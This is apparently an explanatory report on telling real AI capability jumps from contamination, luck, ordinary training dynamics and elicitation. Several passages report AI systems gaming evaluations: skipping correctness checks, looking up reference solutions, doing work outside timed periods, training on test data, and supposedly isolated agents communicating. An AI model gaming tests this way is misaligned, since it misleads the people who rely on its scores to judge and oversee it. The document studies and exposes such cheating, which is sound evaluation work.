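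Only repeated runs of the whole process can show how much of a gain depends on luck, and few researchers report them. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks not used to select it, but only 22% did so for two or more reruns of the whole process.

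## Could the system have seen the answers or gamed the test?

More questions and new random seeds can show that a high score was luck, but some misleading gains persist however often the test is rerun. A model that has memorised an answer can repeat it, and a program that fools a grader once will usually fool it again. In both cases the score rises without the model gaining the ability the test is meant to measure.

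### How the score rises

Contamination comes from training data. Language models learn from huge collections of public text, and benchmark questions and answers often end up on public web pages. Suppose a model could solve a share *p* of a test by ability alone and has memorised the answers to a share *m*. If the memorised questions are as hard as the rest on average, then

expected score = *p* + *m*(1 − *p*)

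A model that could solve half of a test's questions honestly would score 60% if it had memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. If two models have memorised the same answers, both scores rise and the gap between them narrows. Contamination creates a jump when the newer model has seen more of the test than the older one.

Reward hacking doesn't require leaked answers. A grader measures a stand-in for what people want, such as whether code passes certain tests, and the stand-in is never perfect. People may not notice a flaw because genuine attempts at the task rarely trigger it, but a loop that tries thousands of candidates probably will. If each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a flaw that earns full marks, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 independent candidates will trigger it. The loop keeps that candidate, because it scores higher than the genuine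 attempts, and builds the next round on it.

A system can game a test without intending to cheat. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that when cheating succeeds during reinforcement learning, training reinforces the habit. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly rewrote code, calls reward hacking a central failure mode of such systems. An agent can improve its score on an easily computed measure while its code gets no better, or even gets worse, under more realistic tests.

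### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case began on 20 February 2025, when the Japanese start-up Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer. The system wrote kernels, small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run, so the system appeared to be speeding up AI development.

In the system described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), language models translated an operation from PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, into a kernel. An automatic check compared the kernel's output with PyTorch's and measured its speed. The system then showed the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for better ones. It also stored successful kernels as examples for later tasks, which the team described as a form of self-improvement.

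The team reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those 186. A few kernels seemed to be more than 50 times as fast. One ran 112 times as fast as PyTorch immediately after translation, before the loop had done anything to speed it up, which should have raised suspicion. Sakana emphasised the larger numbers in its publicity, claiming speedups of 10 to 100 times for common PyTorch operations (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

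Sakana released the kernels with the paper, so outsiders could test them, and those who did failed to confirm the speedups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and noticed that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, this let the system avoid the correctness check, which made it much easier to produce fast programs because they didn't have to be correct.

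By 24 February Sakana had confirmed the fault, apologised and promised to revise the paper. It said the system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Before publication, Sakana had caught the system cheating in a different way and thrown out those results, but it missed this fault.

In September 2025 the team published a fuller correction, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the benchmark's tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

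A few such results can greatly raise an average. If 196 of 200 kernels are 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch and the other four appear to be 100 times as fast, the average speedup is about 3.5, but the median is still 1.5. The team also built a more robust benchmark that tries each kernel on varied inputs and times it in several ways. The system still achieved speedups of up to 2.5 times on that benchmark, though this was far less than the publicity had suggested.

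Other researchers have remained careful with the archive. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with Sakana's. For each problem, it screened Sakana's fastest kernel for signs of gaming and moved to the next if it found any.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, recommends checking reported speeds against the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second, so the calculation needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish sooner can't have done the work. The check would miss a false result that took longer than this minimum, and the lab warns that new exploits keep appearing after it patches the old ones, often in forms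 that are harder to detect.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

Contamination can be harder to spot because a memorised solution may be correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had created. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests.

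OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests rejected correct solutions that weren't written in a particular way, for example with a function name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests rejected correct solutions that lacked features the task had not asked for.

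The company also had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details from the problem's text, for some of the problems.

The two faults made each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also meet requirements the task doesn't state. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for. The model reproduced the parameter from memory in its written reasoning, along with roughly which software release had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

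The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems were extremely difficult or impossible to pass honestly. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%. Six weeks later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 flawed problems. It may have guessed the unstated requirements or remembered them.

Anthropic tested the second possibility by removing the problems that its memorisation detectors flagged, which made up 8 to 15% of each SWE-bench test. The model's lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, narrowed by at most 3.5 points. The original lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13 points, so the memorisation that Anthropic could detect explains at most a little over a quarter of it. The company admits that its detectors are imperfect and that the model may have memorised some of the harder problems. Most of the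 improvement over Opus 4.6 was probably real, but 93.9% is hard to accept as the share of such problems the model could solve without memorisation.

### A jump over a weekend

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In May 2026 the AI company Poolside described a different problem with that test. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the score of one of the company's models jumped 20% over a weekend during a reinforcement learning run, to about 64%. That score would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models.

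Other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the team suspected reward hacking. The test environments still contained the reference solutions, and the agent was looking them up. After the team removed this material, a review showed that agents also searched for solutions online. Telling the agents explicitly not to cheat reduced the behaviour but did not end it, and the team found similar behaviour in other popular agents.

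It was not always clear what counted as cheating. On another benchmark, the agent found published code for a similar but not identical problem. Good programmers routinely do this, so whether it should count as cheating depends on what the test is for.

Anthropic found two new kinds of exploit when it tested Mythos Preview on AI research tasks. In a task to speed up language model training, Mythos Preview did most of the work outside the timed period. In a forecasting task, it trained its forecaster on data reserved for the test. Anthropic excluded every trial that failed its validation checks, and people reviewed all the highest-scoring trials.

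In the scores that remained, Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of 52 times on the training task, compared with 34 times for Opus 4.6, so the exploits that Anthropic detected don't account for the reported gain. Very large speedups can be real, since their size depends heavily on how slow the original code was. The model's best result on a separate kernel task was a speedup of 399 times.

### What each check can miss

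The most direct protection against memorised answers is to use questions written after the model's training data ended. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after that date for Mythos Preview. The model scored 97.6% on its proofs, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. It can't have memorised these solutions, but the test has only six problems, and new questions don't protect against a bad grader. Three AI models marked the proofs, two of them Anthropic's own. The company used the lowest of the three marks, and the third judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

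Testers can check for memorized answers by rewording old questions so that the correct answer changes but the difficulty stays about the same. Anthropic did this with 100 questions from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, after it found most of the benchmark's questions and answers in its training data. Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. This suggests that memorization contributed little to the original scores, although the new versions may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small effect. Some tests can't be reworded fairly. Anthropic left out its results on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, because it could not write equivalent versions of enough of the questions.

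A tester can also check for memorised answers by taking away the tools that a task is supposed to require. BrowseComp measures how well an agent finds obscure facts on the web. Without web access or time to reason, Mythos Preview got 24% of the answers right, or 15% when Anthropic counted only short responses. Anthropic treats the 15% as a rough upper limit on memorisation. With its tools, the model scored 86.9%, only 3.2 points above Opus 4.6, so the whole lead could come from a difference in what the two models had memorised.

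A private test set keeps questions out of the training data as long as nobody leaks them. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI has experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work, which is expensive. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions or the marking. If a developer tests many versions on the same private set and keeps the best, much of the winning score can come from luck or a flaw in the grader.

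Reading transcripts, the records of what an agent did, can reveal cheating that isn't visible in the score. METR (2026) reports that agents had cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on its long tasks. Poolside uses AI judges to search transcripts for cheating, but Adams and colleagues point out that these judges catch only known kinds of cheating. A memorised answer may also leave no trace in the transcript. Repeated runs count as separate evidence only if they are independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated during a July 2026 evaluation, so their runs were not independent.

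Independent reruns are especially good at catching a developer's own mistakes. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that he described as the world's top open-source model. According to The Decoder, his company had checked the model for overlap with the test questions. But outside researchers struggled to reproduce the scores, and some people alleged fraud.

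About a month later, the founder of the company that had supplied the training data blamed a bug in the evaluation code (VentureBeat, 2024). After the correction, the score on MATH, a mathematics test, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, while a few other scores rose slightly. Some critics still doubted the explanation.

Such failures seem to be uncommon among the leading developers. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the scores developers reported on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results. Most matched closely, and the group concluded that systematic overstatement was rare for models released between 2023 and 2025. But a rerun will reproduce any gain from memorised answers if it uses the same questions, and any gain from an exploit if it uses the same faulty grader.

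## Can ordinary training produce a real and sudden jump?

A jump can appear on new questions, with a sound grader and in repeated tests, and still not be self-improvement. Even when developers keep the learning rule, the source of data and the budget fixed, a model can make almost no visible progress for most of a training run and then master a task quickly. The gain is real, because the model can now do something it couldn't do before. Researchers have produced such jumps many times in small models, and a little algebra explains the simplest case.

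### A long wait under a constant rule

Imagine a learner that chooses between two actions, A and B. Choosing A earns a reward of 1 and choosing B earns nothing. A single adjustable number θ, called the logit, sets the probability *p* of choosing A:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The average reward is *p*, and it rises by *p*(1 − *p*) for each unit that θ rises. The policy gradient method, a basic form of reinforcement learning, changes θ at a speed proportional to that slope. Each change in θ then moves *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so the slope counts twice:

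rate of change of *p* = *p*²(1 − *p*)²

One factor of *p* is there because the learner gets a reward only when it chooses A, and the other because *p* changes very little with θ when *p* is close to zero. At a success rate of 0.1%, *p* grows by about one millionth per unit of time. At 50%, it grows more than 60,000 times as fast under the same rule.

The time needed to get from one success rate to another is the difference between the values of this function at the two rates:

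F(*p*) = 2 ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + 1/(1 − *p*) − 1/*p*

The table compares this learner with one that is shown the right action every time, as in supervised learning. The supervised learner's *p* grows at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)².

| Success rate | Time with reward only | Time when shown the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 2 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 2 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 13 |
| 90% to 99% | 95 | 92 |

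A learner trained only on reward takes about 1,000 units to reach a 10% success rate, then only 27 more to reach 90%. When the starting success rate *p* is small, reaching 10% takes roughly 1/*p* units, so a learner that started at 0.01% would need about 10,000. Supervised learning removes this long wait.

These equations come from *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), which studies what happens when one network learns several tasks by reward. If the tasks share weights, progress on one can lower performance on another. After mastering the first task, the network starts the second from a very low success rate, so the total score rises in steps. In simulations with eight tasks, each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before. The plateaus vanished when the team trained a separate network for each task or switched to supervised learning.

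This process involves feedback, because the learner trains on its own choices. Each gain makes the next one faster until the success rate reaches 50%, and then progress slows as the learner masters the task. The learning rule never changes and the feedback concerns only that one task, so this is not recursive self-improvement, though someone who saw only the accelerating part of the curve could mistake it for that.

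Language models usually learn from rewards by a more elaborate method. In GRPO, a common one, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores, which speeds up learning when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the success rate *p* then changes at a speed proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(3/2). By that formula, going from 0.1% to 10% takes about five times as long as going from 10% to 90%, compared with nearly 40 times as long with the simpler method.

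That formula describes average behaviour, but real training also depends on when the model happens to produce a right answer. If every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO has no right answer to compare them with, so the model does not change. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates the expected wait in a simplified model with one right and one wrong response. With 16 answers per group and a success rate of one in a thousand, it takes about 63 groups on average to get one that contains a right answer. At one in a million, it takes about 62,500.

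### Sudden gains from reward training

Real language models can behave in much the same way. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a small programming language for the solutions, so the model could not have seen any solutions in its earlier training. On one family of puzzles, the model failed all 128 attempts at every problem.

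Training with a pass-or-fail reward didn't improve the model, because no program ever passed. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program got right. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. The researchers switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, starting from a checkpoint of that run. For about 450 steps the model still solved less than 1% of problems, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

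An all-or-nothing score can make such a rise look steeper, but going from no successes in 128 attempts to near-certain success is a large gain in ability by any measure. The researchers contributed to the rise by choosing when to give partial credit and when to stop, but the long plateau and the jump both came after their last change to the scoring rule.

A second experiment by the same team is cleaner in this respect. The team trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using 6,000 problems and a pass-or-fail reward throughout. The model could solve a few of these problems before training, but its success rate stayed near zero for most of the first 200 steps and then jumped to about 70%.

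Whether training produces a jump can depend on which problems are in the training set. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model could already perform single operations and had to learn to chain them together. When a training set contains chains of many lengths, the model can learn from the short ones, which brings slightly longer ones within reach, so it improves fairly steadily. If the next chains up are many times longer than the short ones, the model masters these, stalls for a long time and then jumps.

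Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained language models to multiply numbers of different lengths. With a full range of lengths, the models progressed steadily from easy to hard problems. With the same learning rule but only a few widely spaced lengths, performance on the longer numbers either stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, or never improved substantially.

A plateau doesn't guarantee a later jump. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes a substantial group of hard problems that models sometimes solved during training, and were rewarded for solving, but never got better at. The two-action learner can't reproduce this, because its success rate eventually rises whenever it is above zero. The success rate on one of Sun and colleagues' harder puzzle families also stayed at zero, even with partial credit.

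### Grokking

The best-known sudden jump happened in training without rewards. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around. In arithmetic modulo 97, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 90 + 10 gives 3. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, which gave the networks no information about its size or order. They trained the networks on some of the entries in a table and tested them on the rest.

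In one run, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 steps, but it showed little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on that half was not nearly perfect until close to step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this delayed success grokking. The network had apparently memorised its examples early and found the general rule much later, with no new data in between.

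The rise was less sudden than the usual graph suggests. Its horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the steps from 100,000 to 1,000,000 take up the same width as those from 100 to 1,000. On an ordinary axis, the flat stretch before the first signs of generalisation would take up about a tenth of the run. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that grokking looks less remarkable on plots of loss than on plots of accuracy.

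Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network works internally. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network represented each number as a rotation. It added *a* and *b* by combining their rotations and selecting the number that matched the total angle, and it did this at five frequencies at once. Removing these five frequencies from its output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

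Knowing the final method, the team could go back to earlier checkpoints and look for it. They found three phases:

1. Up to about epoch 1,400, an epoch being one pass through the training data, the network memorised its examples and made no use of the five frequencies.
2. From 1,400 to 9,400, it gradually built the rotation method. Accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered.
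3. From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded, and performance on new pairs suddenly improved.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, drove the last phase. The rotation method works with smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it once the method works. The networks did not grok without weight decay or something else that discouraged complicated solutions.

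For most of the plateau, the network was making progress that its test score did not reflect. Nanda and colleagues measured this progress in two ways. When they kept only the five frequencies, the loss began to fall well before the ordinary test loss did. When they removed those frequencies, the loss on the training examples rose as training went on, which meant the network was relying on them more and more. The team could not use either measure to predict when the jump would come, and they had to analyze the finished network before they could calculate either one.

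Grokking also depends on having little data. In Power and colleagues' experiments, when the training set was near the minimum size needed, removing 1% of the data could lengthen the wait for the model to generalize by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the gap between training and test accuracy largely closed. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was fairly weak and required an unusual training set-up. Large language model training differs from these experiments in the amount of data, the weight decay and how often each example is repeated. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that the numerical findings on grokking apply to large language models.

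### Induction heads

Language models go through at least one abrupt change in their first phase of training. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when it predicts the next one. One kind, called an induction head, continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", the head attends to the token that followed B the first time and raises the probability of C. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that links each token to the one before it.

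*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form during a short stretch of training. According to Barez and colleagues, this happened after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models studied. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The researchers measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. The overall loss curve, which otherwise fell ever more slowly, also had a small bump in this window.

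To test whether induction heads caused the improvement or merely appeared at the same time, the researchers altered the network to make the heads easier to form. Models with one layer normally can't form them and show no such transition, but the altered one-layer models gained the ability to learn from earlier text. In deeper models, the alteration made the transition come sooner. This is good evidence that the heads caused much of the improvement, at least in small models.

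The loss drops more sharply in a simpler experiment. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer that had to pick the correct label from two examples it had just seen. At first it learned only to choose at random between those two labels, out of five possible labels. Then, just as the induction heads formed, the loss suddenly fell to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%. Barez and colleagues note that in controlled experiments many heads develop gradually and their combined effect produces the sharp drop, so a sudden change in behaviour does not require a sudden change in every part.

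### Learning where to look

Baherwani and colleagues found in June 2026 that other abrupt gains also depend on attention. They tested Pythia models on continuing repeated sequences, completing patterns and working out which person a sentence refers to. Shortly before each skill appeared, some attention heads switched from attending roughly evenly across tokens to concentrating on the few that mattered.

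To test whether this change caused the gains, the team took the first checkpoint that had a skill and the last one that lacked it. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and left the rest unchanged. This recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier model could already do much of the necessary processing, but its heads were not attending to the right tokens. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so "abrupt" here means in less than 1% of training, and the change may have been smooth over several hundred steps.

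Baherwani and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, the network had to predict each of 16 binary digits from three of the 16 digits before them. The total loss fell in steps, and each drop came when the network learned which digits mattered for a particular output. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right digits, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In another task, the network needed only a few neighbouring cells from a row, but longer rows made them harder to find. It made no progress in 10,000 training steps when the rows had 512 cells. With the nudge, the plateau lasted about 100 training steps, however long the rows were.

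This makes the long wait a kind of search. Until a head finds the right tokens, the rest of the network has little useful information to learn from. After that, it can learn quickly. The explanation is convincing for these tasks, but Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether it applies to larger models and more sophisticated skills.

Evidence from even smaller models is weaker. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Early in training, average word length, the number of correct words and the variety of vocabulary all changed at the same point, although the loss curves showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong argue that this agreement points to a real reorganisation, which they call a phase transition, the physics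 term for changes such as water turning to vapour. But all the measures came from the same generated text, and a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so part of the jump may come from how it was measured.

### Why whole models usually improve smoothly

The total loss of a large model falls smoothly even if individual skills appear abruptly, likely because the loss averages over many skills. Suppose a test covers 500 skills, and each jumps instantly from 0% to 100%, at times spread evenly over a training run. Each skill adds only 0.2 points to the average score, so the curve looks almost straight. The average would jump by 20 points only if 100 skills appeared at the same time.

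Barez and colleagues describe a well-known theory of this kind, in which a model learns many separate units of ability at different times because some are more common in the data than others. Some direct evidence for it comes from POLCA, a method that groups training examples whose loss changes in similar ways. Researchers have used it to find concepts that models learned abruptly without any visible sudden change in the total loss.

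A broad jump is still possible if many skills depend on the same component. Induction heads are the clearest example, since using earlier text helps with almost any kind of writing, and their formation is visible in the total loss. Several specialised heads can also form at the same stage of training. Scores on a narrow benchmark can also jump suddenly, because most of its questions may depend on one skill.

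The small size of the models is a more serious limit on the evidence. Power and colleagues' networks had about 400,000 parameters, and the largest Pythia model in Baherwani and colleagues' study had 410 million. Sun and colleagues' experiments show that a 4-billion-parameter model can jump when trained on a single kind of puzzle, but not that a leading commercial model, trained on a wide mixture of tasks, would suddenly become much better at most of them. Sun and colleagues point out that in mixed collections, easier problems hide the hardest ones, and the model trains on each hard problem less often.

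### What such a jump should look like

If ordinary training caused a jump, there should often be signs of it inside the model beforehand. Nanda and colleagues found the rotation method forming thousands of epochs before the jump. Barez and colleagues cite two similar cases in language models. In one, attention to sentence structure developed before scores on a grammar test improved, and when researchers suppressed that attention, the grammatical ability came later. In the other, the components for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was still on a plateau.

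Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective, however. Researchers knew which skill had appeared and studied the finished model before searching its earlier checkpoints for precursors. Failing to find a precursor is weak evidence against ordinary training, because an observer may not know what to look for. Forecasts are sometimes possible. Barez and colleagues describe training small models briefly on a task and using the results to predict whether the ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

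The jump should also recur when someone repeats the run with the same rule, data and budget, though not necessarily at the same step. Barez and colleagues report that abilities generally appear at similar stages in different runs, but that some runs differ substantially and a few of the smaller Pythia models never acquired the skill that others did. One failed rerun would not rule out ordinary training, but if the gain came back in most of ten runs, it could hardly depend on a discovery that the system made only once.

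Finally, most of the gain should be confined to related tasks. After the jump on bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues' model solved 70 to 85% of new problems at the difficulty it had trained on. It solved 50 to 75% of slightly harder ones, but less than 10% of the hardest. It could combine skills it had learned separately, solving 60 to 70% of problems that required two at once. On problems that required a qualitatively different approach, such as finding starting positions that make a ball repeat its path forever, its success rate stayed near zero.

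The same researchers also tried preparing the model for the difficult family of Manufactoria puzzles by first training it on one of two other families, which were about equally hard. One involved recognising patterns of colours, as the difficult family did, and the model then learned to solve nearly all the difficult puzzles. The other treated the colours as binary numbers, and the model's success rate on the difficult puzzles stayed low. If training had made the model better at learning in general, both kinds of preparation should have helped.

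## Was the ability already in the model?

A small change can sharply raise a model's score by getting it to use an ability it already had. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The model couldn't run code, so it wrote a program and predicted what the program would print. Adding that sentence couldn't have taught the model mathematics, so it must have had the ability beforehand. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the effect depends on the model.

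This is elicitation. Training can do it too, and then it is much harder to tell from learning.

### What the old model can do in many attempts

One way to look for unused ability is to let the old model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@1 is the ordinary score. If a model has an 8% chance of solving each problem on any independent attempt, then

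pass@32 = 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93%

Suppose training raises a model's success rate per attempt from 8% to 90% on each problem. Within 32 tries, the old model would have found a right answer to 93% of the problems. Training may therefore only have moved probability from the model's bad answers to its good ones, even though the model seems to have learned a new subject.

The average score alone can't show whether the ability was already in the model. A model that always solves 8 problems in 100 and never solves the other 92 also scores 8%, and its pass@32 is still 8%. If training takes that model to 90%, it has gained the ability to solve at least 82 problems. Someone has to sample the old model repeatedly to find out which case applies.

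Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this for models before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on mathematics, and other models on programming and on problems with images. The trained models were ahead at pass@1, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. In another training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve, but could no longer solve some that it used to solve occasionally.

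Lucky guesses probably explain little of the result, though a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess right. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for 5 of the 6 it solved in AIME. The curves also crossed in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

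Yue and colleagues also argue that the original models could already produce the trained models' solutions, because they gave those solutions a fairly high probability. They checked this on only two problems, so it adds little evidence. By contrast, a model trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its original at every *k* they plotted.

### Tasks the old model never solved

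If Yue and colleagues were right about reinforcement learning in general, the old model's pass@k would be a rough ceiling on what it could achieve through such training. The main reply is that they tested fairly short training on familiar kinds of problem. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer on more varied tasks. They limited how far the model could drift from a reference point, which they reset periodically. Their models beat the originals across a wide range of *k*, including on tasks where the original failed every attempt. One of these was BoxNet, which was not in the training set. According to a summary by leonericsson (2025), *Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language*, the original failed it entirely and the trained model was nearly perfect.

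The jump that Sun and colleagues produced on their Manufactoria puzzles is harder to explain as mere elicitation. They tested the original model on 100 problems, with 128 attempts at each, and all 12,800 attempts failed. If the problems were equally hard, that would put the model's success rate below about 1 in 4,000. The rate later rose to nearly 100%.

Later work suggests both sides are right about different kinds of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning left pass@256 slightly below the original model's on average, but a curriculum built around the limits of the model's ability could extend those limits. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned through reinforcement to solve problems with three to five parts if they had already seen some two-part problems, but did not improve at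 all if they had seen only the separate parts. Another group had found that reinforcement can teach models to combine skills they already have, so the result probably depends on the set-up. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a fully controlled experiment, also found that reinforcement worked better after a stage of preparatory training, by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks.

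The evidence on agents is thinner. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents 64 attempts at each problem. On one set of questions, reinforcement learning raised the number solved from 77 to 81, with five problems gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about a fifth of the time.

The word "never" is also a problem, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability and would write almost any solution given enough attempts. On the 20-step task from the measurement example, a model with 98% accuracy per step succeeds 67% of the time. With 50% accuracy per step, it would succeed about once in a million attempts, and a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly show no successes. If training raised a model's accuracy per step from 50% to 98%, it would seem to have learned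 something new when judged on whole tasks, but to have become more reliable when judged on single steps. Both descriptions are reasonable, and pass@k can't settle which is better.

### A few decisive words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the parts of an answer where training makes the difference. Reinforcement learning had raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model usually began with "Alright". When the team forced the original model to begin with that word, its score rose to 13.2%, which is about a third of the gain from training.

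The team then let the original model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain. When the team kept the forced opening but inserted the original model's own first choice at points of disagreement, the score was only 14.7%. The original model evidently had most of the skills it needed but did not use them at the right points. Training taught it a small number of useful decisions, which is more than a prompt did but much less than teaching it mathematics.

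### Rewards that contain no answers

If training mostly brings out existing ability, the reward might not need to be correct. Shao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly poor rewards. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 over two baseline scores for the untrained model, first the 49.4% they reported and then the higher 64.3% cited in *Spurious Rewards*, a summary by the research group at the chip company Graphcore.

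| What earned a reward | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points | 14.2 points |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Nothing: rewards were random | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones when measured against the published baseline, but less than half against the higher baseline. Against the higher baseline, rewarding the format produced no gain. Shao's paper was one of those whose starting scores Chandak and colleagues criticised. Shao's team had itself noticed how sensitive the model was to prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as random rewards did.

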